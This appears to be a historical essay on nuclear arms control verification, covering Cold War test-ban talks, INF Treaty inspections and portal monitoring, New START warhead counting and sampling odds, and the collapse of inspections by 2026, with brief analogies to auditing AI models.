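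Washington was also divided over how much doubt to accept. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would have accepted an imperfect system if it still discouraged cheating, while conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. Kennedy was prepared to go down to six inspections, or even five, if the arrangements were right. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, thought that a treaty carried some risk, but less than having no treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, doubted that anyone could verify a ban, but they also wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and more inspections would not have met that objection.

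*The politics of verification* (1993), a journal article with the same title as Gallagher's book, describes a similar pattern in later talks on limiting tests. Opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then treated them as a fatal flaw. According to the article, the main obstacle was that several American administrations were unwilling to face the real question, rather than the difficulty of verifying a ban.

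### Why Moscow refused

The reason Soviet leaders gave most often was fear of espionage. After the inspection talks failed, Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspections were trying to bring spies into the country. Kennedy had assured Khrushchev that he would not let inspections be used to gather other information. But American officials hoped to learn more than whether the Soviet Union was testing nuclear weapons. Burr and Montford find that these officials were influenced a good deal by the belief that inspection would open up Soviet society to "qualified observers", as Eisenhower put it in 1959.

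Fear of espionage helps explain why Moscow wanted few visits, by invitation and only in certain regions, but not what inspectors might have found that was worth losing a treaty over.

The Soviet Union probably kept inspectors out partly to hide its military weakness. In January 1960 Khrushchev boasted that it could "literally" wipe any attacker "off the face of the earth" (CIA, 1960), but it had only a handful of launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is unusually direct evidence, because leaders seldom admit to such a motive, although he wrote it years afterwards.

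The timing of the refusals fits less well with the idea that Moscow was mainly hiding its shortage of missiles. American satellites had revealed the shortage by the autumn of 1961, so inspectors had less left to reveal and Moscow should have become more willing to admit them. Instead it withdrew its earlier acceptance of inspection in November 1961. A year later, Khrushchev offered two or three visits but would not allow more. The shortage also cannot explain why the refusals continued into the 1970s, when the Soviet Union roughly equaled the United States in nuclear weapons.

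The wish to protect a closed society better explains the later refusals. The Soviet government controlled where foreigners could travel and what its own citizens could know, and inspectors with a right of entry would have been an exception to both controls. This would also explain why the policy changed under Gorbachev, who was loosening controls at home. The explanation is hard to test, though, because it predicts refusal in almost every year before Gorbachev. It also has to account for Khrushchev's offer of a few visits, which suggests that he was willing to bargain over how closed Soviet society would be.

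Soviet leaders also had reason to doubt that the American offers were sincere. In 1954 Eisenhower told his National Security Council that accepting a pause in testing could put the Russians "on the spot". According to an official report in the National Library of New Zealand, Moscow had complained about the Baruch Plan that the Americans insisted on inspection until the Soviet Union offered some, and then seemed to find it less important. Yet Khrushchev rejected Open Skies even though he said in 1955 that he believed Eisenhower was sincere about it.

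In June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington, which Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. Within two months the Soviet Union had signed a test ban without inspectors. Greater trust made a treaty possible, but it did not change what inspectors might see. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that a state may refuse inspection because of what inspectors would learn, even when it wants the deal. The Baruch Plan is the clearest exception, since Stalin wanted the bomb that the plan would have forbidden.

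### Two treaties without inspectors

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory. Air sampling, for instance, picks up radioactive debris from an atmospheric test after wind carries it across a border. The United States had suggested such a ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963.

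The treaty largely ended the superpowers' contribution to radioactive fallout, but both could still test underground, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped them develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. The Joint Chiefs supported it only after the White House met their conditions on further testing and better national means of monitoring. Kennedy had wanted a ban largely to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but the treaty was a weak barrier because a new nuclear power could develop a bomb through underground tests. France and China did not sign and went on to test in the atmosphere.

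The two SALT I agreements of 1972 relied on "national technical means", such as satellites, instead of inspectors. According to a history published by SIPRI, the phrase first appeared in one of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what the other side was counting.

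Satellite images could show how many silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The Interim Agreement did not limit that number, and both countries kept fitting several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals grew while their launcher counts stayed within the limits. The agreement also left out bombers and did not limit spare missiles in storage. Countries without their own satellites had to rely on what the superpowers told them, which many found unsatisfactory.

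National technical means were also of little use against weapons made in laboratories, for much the same reason that a satellite cannot show what a data centre is computing. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, describes how the failure to agree on inspections for a test ban also held back efforts to verify bans on chemical and biological weapons. When anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, other governments could not establish the cause until relations improved and Moscow released more information.

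## How the INF Treaty put inspectors at missile factories

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It also let each country send inspectors to the other's missile bases and station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The United States had asked for inspections on Soviet soil for more than thirty years. When the Soviet Union agreed, American officials began to worry about exposing their own secrets and reduced their demands.

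### Why Moscow agreed

Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and first accepted foreign inspectors at military exercises, where they would see less than at a missile plant. Under the Stockholm agreement of September 1986, which the superpowers signed with 33 European states, Moscow and the other signatories gave up the right to refuse inspections of large exercises by teams of four foreign officers. The agreement exposed little. States made only five such inspections in 1987, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, a chapter of an official American history.

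In *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, Hotta (2021) credits the decision to Gorbachev, the new foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and the Soviet diplomat in Stockholm, who overcame opposition from the KGB and the armed forces. Hotta doubts that the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 was decisive. On this account, the Soviet Union had about as much to hide as before, but the officials who most wanted secrecy had lost influence.

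That summer, American seismologists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, also set up instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. The group's agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences bound neither government, but it brought foreigners with instruments to a region that Khrushchev's negotiators had argued about for years.

In early 1987, Moscow would still sign a missile treaty only as part of a package with limits on long-range weapons and missile defences. That February, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to drop this condition (National Security Archive, 2019). His reasons were mostly political. He argued that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and that only a large Soviet concession would produce a treaty before Reagan left office. The Politburo agreed the next day. In April, Gorbachev offered Secretary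 of State George Shultz more inspection than the United States was prepared to accept.

Moscow also wanted the American missiles out of Europe because they could reach Soviet territory very quickly. The Soviet military supported the treaty for that reason, although many officers objected to giving up their shorter-range missiles as well.

### Washington retreats from "anywhere, anytime"

The United States presented its inspection plan in Geneva on 12 March 1987. The plan included challenge inspections, short-notice visits to sites where another party suspects a violation. The inspected state would have no right to refuse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*. An official conceded that Soviet inspectors could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters, but didn't expect them to, because the Americans would then ask to see KGB headquarters.

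American officials had considered the risk to their own secrets before. A Pentagon-sponsored study, *An Assessment of the Utility of On Site Inspection for INF* (1983), had a section on "collateral intelligence concerns" at American missile sites. But the question became urgent only when Moscow seemed likely to agree to inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* (1987) quoted Shultz as saying that it was easy to talk about verification, "but when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter". It also reported the view of Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, that the more open country had more to learn from mutual inspection. Michael Krepon, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, saw no point in searching for hidden weapons. Inspectors could open a lot of secret doors without ever being sure they had found everything, he said,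 and the Soviets would be opening American doors too.

How much inspection Moscow had accepted is less certain than the usual account suggests. The National Security Archive writes that it accepted inspections at any time and place, to the Americans' surprise. But the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), a once-secret staff paper, records that the Soviet draft treaty of April 1987 left out challenge inspections. The draft went further than the American one in other respects and would have opened privately owned factories and American bases in third countries to inspection. Soviet negotiators boasted in public that their plan was the more intrusive, but in Geneva they could not explain important parts of it. Gorbachev had probably accepted wide inspection in principle without working out what it would cover. His acceptance in principle was enough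 to make American agencies consider what would happen if he followed through.

In late August the United States backed away from its own proposal for challenge inspections. Time reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies had resisted the proposal because they feared that the Soviets might accept it. A Pentagon official told the magazine that the idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". American negotiators first limited challenge inspections to a few facilities, and the final treaty allowed none at undeclared sites.

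The Reagan administration gave a different reason, which was that a total ban needed less inspection. Until July 1987 the plan had been for each side to keep missiles with 100 warheads outside Europe, but Gorbachev then agreed to eliminate them all. The administration's reason was partly true. If some missiles are legal, an SS-20 seen on a railway might be one of them, and its owner can keep making and testing the type, whereas under a total ban any sighting is a violation. But the agency's paper also records that officials weighed the benefits of challenge inspections against Soviet access to sensitive or privately owned sites in the United States, and accepted less inspection.

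In Coe and Vaynman's nuclear example, by contrast, a total ban needed more monitoring than a limit. The INF Treaty probably differed because a few hidden SS-20s would have added little to the thousands of long-range warheads both superpowers kept.

Some American officials may never have wanted Moscow to accept "anywhere, anytime" inspections. According to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2012), parts of the administration opposed any agreement and argued for such inspections because the demand was unrealistic. By December the two sides had partly swapped roles. In talks on long-range weapons, the Soviet marshal Sergei Akhromeyev offered inspections to count the bombs on each bomber, and the American negotiator Paul Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that."

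### What inspectors could see

The treaty provided for five main kinds of inspection.

| Inspection | Period | Notice before arrival in the country | Largest team | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | July–August 1988 | 16 hours | 10 | Count missiles and equipment against the declared lists |
| Elimination | 1988–1991 | 72 hours | 20 | Watch the host destroy its missiles |
| Close-out | After each base closed | 16 hours | 10 | Confirm that missile activity had ended |
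| Short-notice | 1988–2001 | 16 hours | 10 | Recheck declared and former sites |
| Portal monitoring | 1988–2001 | None, as inspectors lived on site | 30 | Watch what left one factory |

Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The inspecting side first notified the host that a team was coming, but not where it would go. The team leader named the site between 4 and 24 hours after landing, and the host had to take the team there within nine hours. Soviet negotiators had resisted such short notice, saying they needed time to arrange transport and prepare the site, but the Americans insisted on some surprise.

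Short-notice inspection teams had to choose from a list of declared sites and could not enter missile factories. The list included 133 sites in the Soviet Union and 31 in the United States, according to International Information Programs, an American government information service, as well as sites in allied countries.

Under the INF Treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors at a site could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile, missile stage or launcher. If one was too small, they could only measure the outside. If a room was big enough but the host could show that no missile would fit through the door, they had no further right to inspect it. A base commander could therefore keep a safe or a small code room closed without raising suspicion. The Soviet Union had at first wanted inspectors only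 to count the missiles that the host chose to show them.

Inspectors could measure a banned missile from outside but could not take it apart. They brought tape measures, scales and radiation detectors, which the host examined at the airport to check that they had no other use. The host took any photographs with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. If something still looked suspicious after the host had explained it, both sides recorded the question in the inspection report. The inspectors could not force open a door, so serious disputes went to their governments.

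### Living outside the factory gate

Once both sides had agreed to ban the missiles completely, the Americans thought they no longer needed to watch factories permanently. But in October 1987 Soviet negotiators told them that the first stage of the SS-20, the main Soviet missile under the ban, looked very much like that of the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Soviet Union had assembled SS-20s at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, and was still assembling SS-25s there.

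The Soviet side proposed portal monitoring, an originally American idea in which inspectors permanently watch what leaves a factory's gate but do not enter the factory. In return, the United States offered to let Soviet inspectors monitor a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for its banned Pershing II missile. They had less to learn there, because the United States made no permitted missile that resembled a banned one, but Moscow got equal treatment.

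The first inspectors reached both sites on 2 July 1988. They could watch the exits day and night and walk the perimeter, but they could not enter the plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. The Americans had to declare any departing vehicle large enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing II, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. Declared vehicles took a separate road to the Soviet inspectors, who checked the cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod, according to another chapter from the Federation of American Scientists. The inspectors watched smaller vehicles leave but did not check their cargo.

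Votkinsk was harder to inspect because large missiles were supposed to leave the plant. The Americans weighed and measured each big vehicle. If it was large and heavy enough to hold an SS-20 but was declared to carry no missile, the Soviets had to show that it carried none. If the Soviets declared a missile, it stayed in its sealed canister while the Americans measured the canister and, under the treaty, imaged the inside. The image would show the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on an SS-20 and 3.07 metres on an SS-25. The inspectors only needed to detect this 20-centimetre difference, so the image did not have to show much else.

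Eight times a year, the inspectors could also have a canister opened at one end and look inside. If 80 canisters left in a year and one held an SS-20, inspectors who chose eight at random would have a one in ten chance of finding it. If ten held SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about two in three. The openings were therefore a fair deterrent to rebuilding an SS-20 force, though they would probably miss a single smuggled missile.

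The host country closely controlled the inspectors' lives. In a letter included in a chapter from the Federation of American Scientists, Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse at Votkinsk, described 30 people living on about 2.5 acres. She wrote that they had to ask a day in advance to go out, were often refused, and always had an escort. The Soviet inspectors in Utah had flats with a swimming pool and a tennis court, and gave talks to local clubs, but they could not visit private homes. These restrictions made sense because inspectors who stay for months can learn much more about a place than a team that leaves after a day.

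### The cargo scanner dispute

The Americans planned to image the canisters with CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railway wagon. It wasn't ready for the first 20 months, so until March 1990 they relied on outside measurements and the eight openings.

In February 1990, after the X-ray scanner was installed, Soviet officials raised objections about its safety, its joint operation and the storage of its magnetic tapes. The tapes were probably the most sensitive point, because American analysts could study a recorded image of a modern Soviet missile for years after an inspector saw it at the gate.

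A wagon carrying a missile left the plant on 1 March. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it, and the Soviet officials refused. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building in the American compound, where the inspectors watched it for eight days. On 9 March the plant's officials said they would remove it without a scan and send out more wagons. Peterson protested that they were denying the United States its treaty rights, then asked them to open the canister, which they did. Two more wagons left that day after only a manual inspection.

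Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze, and the two governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days the experts agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let the scanner take the measurements the treaty allowed. The scanner was in use by the end of March. The right to open canisters probably helped contain the dispute, because the Americans could see that the first wagon did not hold an SS-20, though they had less assurance about the other two.

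### One warhead or three

Inspectors also needed a way to tell the same two missiles apart at the bases. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases for SS-25s, which travelled in sealed canisters on mobile launchers, and American negotiators feared that a canister might hide an SS-20. An inspector could distinguish the missiles from outside the canister by measuring the neutrons from their nuclear warheads, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one.

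The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors checked that a canister held an SS-25 and not an SS-20. In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark readings at one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s, and Soviet escorts confirmed the results. On later visits, inspectors measured each SS-25 canister from outside and compared the result with the benchmark. They accepted the missile as an SS-25 if the two differed by no more than 50 per cent; otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened, whatever its reading. This guarded against an SS-20 refitted with a single warhead, which might have passed the neutron test.

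The tolerance could be this wide because the test only had to distinguish one warhead from three. But the inspectors still saw and recorded the neutron readings, which reveal something about the warhead itself. They had no information barrier, which is equipment that measures a warhead and shows inspectors only a yes or no.

The United States could also check by satellite. Up to six times a year, it could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of its SS-25 garages and move the missiles into view. It made six requests in the first year, and the missiles stood outside for 12 hours each time, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

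### What the treaty achieved and what it missed

By the end of May 1991 the two countries had eliminated all their declared missiles. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 and the United States 846, a total of 2,692, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Inspectors checked 7,681 missiles and other listed items in the first two months of inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each side used all 60 of its short-notice inspections for the first three years, out of 185 allowed over the treaty's 13 years of inspections.

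The treaty did not require either country to destroy its nuclear warheads. Each country removed the nuclear device and the guidance system before destroying a missile, partly because American officials thought it would be very difficult to verify that a warhead had been destroyed. Each could keep the nuclear material, so the treaty reduced the number of missiles much more reliably than the number of bombs.

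Inspectors also had no right to search undeclared sites. In 1990 the United States learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23s, a banned type of missile that Moscow had supplied before the treaty and not declared. Challenge inspections in those countries might have found them, but only if someone had known where to look.

The treaty's inspection rights expired in 2001, before the dispute that ended the treaty began. The United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range that the treaty prohibited. American officials raised the matter with Congress in 2011 and with Moscow in 2013, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia replied that the missile's range was too short for the treaty to apply. *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2018) reports that Russia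 refused in December 2018 to let the Americans examine the missile.

An inspection might not have settled the dispute over the 9M729. The INF inspectors had worked from an agreed list of missile types, so they usually had to decide only whether an object was on the list. But the two governments disagreed about how far this new missile could fly, which an inspector cannot establish by measuring it. The best evidence would have come from flight tests, and the United States presented some of its case to allies in classified briefings, so it had secrets to protect as well. Washington gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019 and the treaty lapsed six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

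## How New START counted warheads without showing them

In April 2010 the United States and Russia signed New START, which limited each of them to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Its inspectors had a harder job than those under the INF Treaty, who mainly had to recognise banned missiles. New START inspectors had to find out how many warheads a permitted missile carried, and the host did not have to let them see a bare warhead.

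The treaty made this easier by counting each reentry vehicle, the cone that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere, as one warhead, whether or not it held a bomb. Inspectors never had to establish that a warhead was real, because a state that mounted a dummy would only use up part of its own allowance. The rule for bombers was cruder, counting each deployed bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

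### What each side declared

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) says that the two governments exchanged a database twice a year listing the locations, numbers and technical characteristics of the weapons under the treaty. Between exchanges they notified each other of changes. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that Russia, for example, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk plant and then report its arrival, which helped American satellites track it.

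Each missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier, in effect a permanent serial number. The country that owned the weapon applied the identifier with its own technology and shared it with the other side. Inspectors at a base could read the identifiers of the spare missiles there and compare them with the database. A country that secretly built extra missiles would have had to leave them unnumbered or copy existing numbers, and an inspector who came across one could have noticed the missing or duplicate number.

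The exchange of flight-test data was much more limited. A missile under test radios measurements of its performance to the ground, and each side gave the other recordings from no more than five launches a year. The state that ran the tests chose which launches to share. New START didn't limit how much weight a missile could lift, so neither side really needed these recordings to check compliance.

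### One visit to a missile base

To check a missile in a Russian silo, American inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice and flew a team of up to ten to one of two agreed airports, where Russian escorts examined their equipment. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base in writing. Russia then had an hour to restrict activity there. After that, no missile could leave, no closed silo could be opened, and nobody could start adding or removing reentry vehicles. The escorts had 24 hours to bring the team to the site.

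At the base, the Russian escorts handed over a written statement of how many reentry vehicles each deployed missile there carried. The American team leader then chose one missile to inspect. This order mattered because Russia had to commit to a number for every missile before it knew which one the Americans would pick.

The inspectors chose the missile, but the host controlled almost everything that followed, as the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* describes. A Russian escort confirmed the silo's position with a Russian satellite receiver, which the Americans had tested at two known points near the airport and then sealed in a case. The reading only had to fall within 12 seconds of arc of the declared position, or about 370 metres from north to south. The escort selected a spot, normally within 50 metres of the silo, from which the inspectors watched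 the door open and kept the silo's rim in sight.

The host could show the reentry vehicles in the silo, or it could lift off the missile's front section, which holds them, and drive it to another building. If the host moved the section, the inspectors followed it and checked that the building held no other reentry vehicles. They then watched or sealed the exits while Russian technicians inside, out of their sight, removed the outer shroud and put a cover on each reentry vehicle.

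The cover could be soft, hard or a mixture. Inspectors could measure a hard cover before the technicians fitted it but could see only the general shape of a soft one. Each reentry vehicle had to have its own cover, or its own cone on a shared hard cover, so that one bulge could not conceal two warheads. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to count the covered objects from no more than five metres away. Afterwards the team checked the building again in case someone had taken a reentry vehicle off the missile and left it there.

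Covers had caused difficulty under the 1991 START treaty, which New START replaced. An understanding from that period, published by the US Department of Defense, lists the cover for Russia's single-warhead SS-25 missile as 229 centimetres long, with an outer ring 132 centimetres across at the rear. The United States expected Russia to allow extra measurements, visual checks and seals so that inspectors, who could not see under the cover, could confirm how the technicians had fitted it.

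### Proving that something was not a warhead

A missile's front section may also carry objects that are not warheads, such as decoys. If the host declared such an object, the inspectors could demand proof that it was not a warhead. The host could provide that proof with a neutron detector, because plutonium constantly emits neutrons and a harmless piece of metal does not.

The escort first took two background readings at least 50 metres from the missile and averaged them. If the average was B, the limit for the object was B + 4√B, rounded up, so a background of 100 counts gave a limit of 140. The escort then took two readings beside the object, at a point the inspectors selected. If the average of these readings was at or below the limit, the object counted as non-nuclear under the treaty. Neutron counts vary by chance, but the margin was wide enough that a non-nuclear object would fail less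 than once in 10,000 tests. The test was weaker for highly enriched uranium, which emits far fewer neutrons than plutonium.

The detector revealed little about the warheads because nobody pointed it at one. The host could move the real warheads 50 metres away or put a shield in front of them, so a passing result showed only that the object's reading matched the background. INF inspectors, by contrast, distinguished one warhead from three by recording neutron readings from the warheads themselves.

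Inspectors used their own detectors unless the two countries agreed to use the host's. So that both sides could trust the detectors, the treaty let the side that had not supplied them buy or study one of each model beforehand, partly dismantle the sets that arrived at the airport, and test them again before an inspection. Seals protected the sets between these checks. The inspectors brought their own tape measures, torches and seals, but the host supplied the camera and took any photographs.

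Both sides then completed a written report. If the escorts could not resolve an inspector's doubt, the inspectors could ask for a photograph and attach it to the report, but they could not lift a cover. The inspectors could publish what they had learned only if both governments agreed.

Even after a perfect visit, the Americans had not learned what the warheads looked like, how powerful they were or whether they were real. They also learned nothing about warheads in storage, which the treaty did not limit. This gap was large because the United States and Russia are each thought to have a stockpile of more than 5,000 warheads, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

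### How a few visits covered hundreds of missiles

Each side could conduct 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" inspections of bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight were "Type Two" inspections of places with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage sites and test ranges. In a Type One inspection of a missile base, inspectors could count the warheads on one missile. Both countries used these rights heavily. A State Department tally from October of the treaty's second year, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, lists 14 American inspections and 12 Russian ones.

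Ten missiles a year is not many when a state has several hundred, but the host did not know which ones the inspectors would choose. Let N be the number of missiles, k the number with false declarations and n the number that inspectors check. If they choose at random and always count correctly, the chance P of catching at least one false declaration is

P = 1 − [(N − k)/N] × [(N − k − 1)/(N − 1)] × … × [(N − k − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

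Each fraction is the chance that the next missile inspected matches its declaration, given that all the earlier ones did. When n is much smaller than N, P ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ.

Suppose Norland has 400 missiles and Estmark uses eight of its ten Type One visits each year to inspect them, leaving two for bombers. If Norland secretly adds one warhead to each of 200 missiles, Estmark has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding out within a year. If Norland adds one to each of 40, the chance is 57 per cent in the first year and about 92 per cent after three. With only four overloaded missiles, the chance is 8 per cent in a year, but four extra warheads would make almost no difference to the balance between the two countries.

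Ted Warner, who represented the defence secretary at the negotiations, told the Senate roughly this. In testimony quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, he argued that inspections would deter cheating because each side knew the other could uncover discrepancies.

The weak point is that P depends on the number of false declarations, not the number of hidden warheads. A country could therefore lower its risk of being caught by loading its extra warheads onto a few large missiles. If Norland put seven extra warheads on each of 30 missiles, it would gain 210 warheads, yet Estmark's chance of catching it within a year would be only 46 per cent. Estmark could improve its odds by visiting the bases with large missiles more often.

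Sampling also works only on what a state has declared and can present. Inspectors could not open a missile on a submarine at sea, and a missile at a secret site would never be in the sample. The treaty partly dealt with the first problem by letting the team leave without using up a visit if fewer than 30 per cent of a submarine base's deployed missiles were there on the day. The United States had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to detect secret sites. The formula also applies to an auditor who samples an AI model's answers, as long as the auditor draws from all of them.

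### What New START dropped

New START was less intrusive than START in most respects. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) describes its verification system as less costly and complex than START's, as both governments had intended.

| | START (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Warhead check | No more than the fixed number for that type of missile | The actual number on the chosen missile |
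| Missile factories | Permanent monitoring at the gate | Notice when missiles leave |
| Flight-test data | Nearly every test | Up to five tests a year |
| Unique identifiers | Mobile land-based missiles only | All long-range missiles and heavy bombers |

Critics focused on the verification measures lost from START. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, whose subtitle calls the new treaty's verification a Potemkin village, lists twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition under START. It argues that only two of START's main verification provisions survived more or less intact.

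Supporters replied that the 18 visits were equivalent to 28 under START, because one Type One inspection did work that had previously taken two. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that inspectors had 35 sites to cover in Russia, compared with 70 in four former Soviet republics under START. It quotes Admiral Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that each facility would receive almost twice as many inspections a year. That is true only if each Type One visit is counted as two; otherwise, the number of visits per site rose by a little over a quarter.

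Still, New START's warhead check improved on START's. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out, START inspectors had only confirmed that a missile did not exceed the number of warheads attributed to its type. A missile with room for ten warheads counted as ten even if it carried four. New START let each side declare the actual number, which gave inspectors a precise claim to test. The treaty was therefore more intrusive than START only in counting warheads, where its limits required it, and was less intrusive in nearly every other respect.

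New START gave the host 24 hours to bring inspectors to a site, compared with nine under the INF Treaty. Unlike the earlier treaty, it had no inspectors living outside a factory. Neither treaty allowed inspectors to visit an undeclared site on suspicion.

### How the inspections ended

The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. By then they had carried out 328 between them, close to the maximum the treaty allowed. They kept exchanging data and notifications, and in February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, although inspections had not resumed.

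In August 2022, as the United States was trying to restart inspections, Russia announced that it was using a treaty clause to temporarily exempt all its sites. The clause let a state exempt a facility in exceptional circumstances, but the United States had understood that this would be rare, for example when an air base was supporting a military operation or a natural disaster had damaged a site.

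The Russian foreign ministry said that Western sanctions after the invasion of Ukraine had made inspections one-sided. Other countries had closed their airspace to Russian planes and made visas harder to get, so Russian inspectors could not reach the United States, though American inspectors could still reach Russia. Washington replied that nothing prevented the Russians from coming. That November, Russia postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission where the two sides were to discuss the problem. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* records that on 31 January 2023 the State Department announced that Russia was not complying with the treaty.

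Three weeks later Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He complained that the West was asking to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine to attack them and seeking to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but during 2023 it too withheld its twice-yearly data, most notifications and flight-test recordings, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

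The treaty expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The United States was not interested and wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Those six months ended in August with no new treaty.

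Each side has blamed the other. In July, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*). In late September, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

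Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they gave no date and made no arms control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has long resisted such talks because its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

### A right that needed the host's help

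New START gave each side a legal right to inspect, but the host had to issue the visas, clear the flight, drive the team to the base and open the silo. No court could order the host to comply. If it refused, the other side could complain to the joint commission, withhold its own cooperation or leave the treaty. The United States did the first two, but its inspectors never returned to Russia.

Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, Russia may have refused because it was at war with a country that received American weapons and intelligence, so anything an American learned at a Russian base might have become more dangerous. Putin's complaint about attacks on the bases fits this explanation. The timing fits less well, because Ukraine first struck the bomber base at Engels in December 2022, four months after Russia had closed its sites. The inspectors would also have seen no more than they had for nine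 years. It seems more likely that Russia refused mainly to pressure Washington over Ukraine. If so, protecting Russia's secrets with better covers and detectors would not have saved the inspections.

The pandemic probably made it easier for Russia to refuse inspections. They had already stopped, so Russia only had to decline to restart them and didn't have to expel anyone. Data exchanges needed no travel and continued for almost three years longer, but eventually they stopped for political reasons too.

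Inspection by consent still has value. The visits continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and through the sanctions that followed, and they gave each side nine years of direct evidence about the other's missiles. A treaty that let inspectors force their way in would have had stronger terms, but neither government would have signed it.

The evidence also kept some of its value after the visits ended, because loading extra warheads onto hundreds of missiles takes a long time and an adversary may notice the work. In a January 2025 report to Congress, almost five years after the last inspection, the State Department judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. It could not be certain, but the possible excess it identified was still small. An armed force can replace an AI model overnight, so an auditor it shut out would have much less evidence to rely on.

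## Confirming that a warhead is real without learning its design

New START inspectors counted covered objects without having to confirm that they were warheads. Inspectors would need to confirm this under a treaty that limited all warheads, including those in storage, or required states to dismantle some, because a state could hand over dummies and keep the real warheads. But inspectors can't open a warhead, or even study a detailed measurement of one, without learning something about its design. Scientists have been working on this problem since the late 1980s, and an auditor of secret model weights faces much the same one.

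### Ten minutes beside a Soviet warhead

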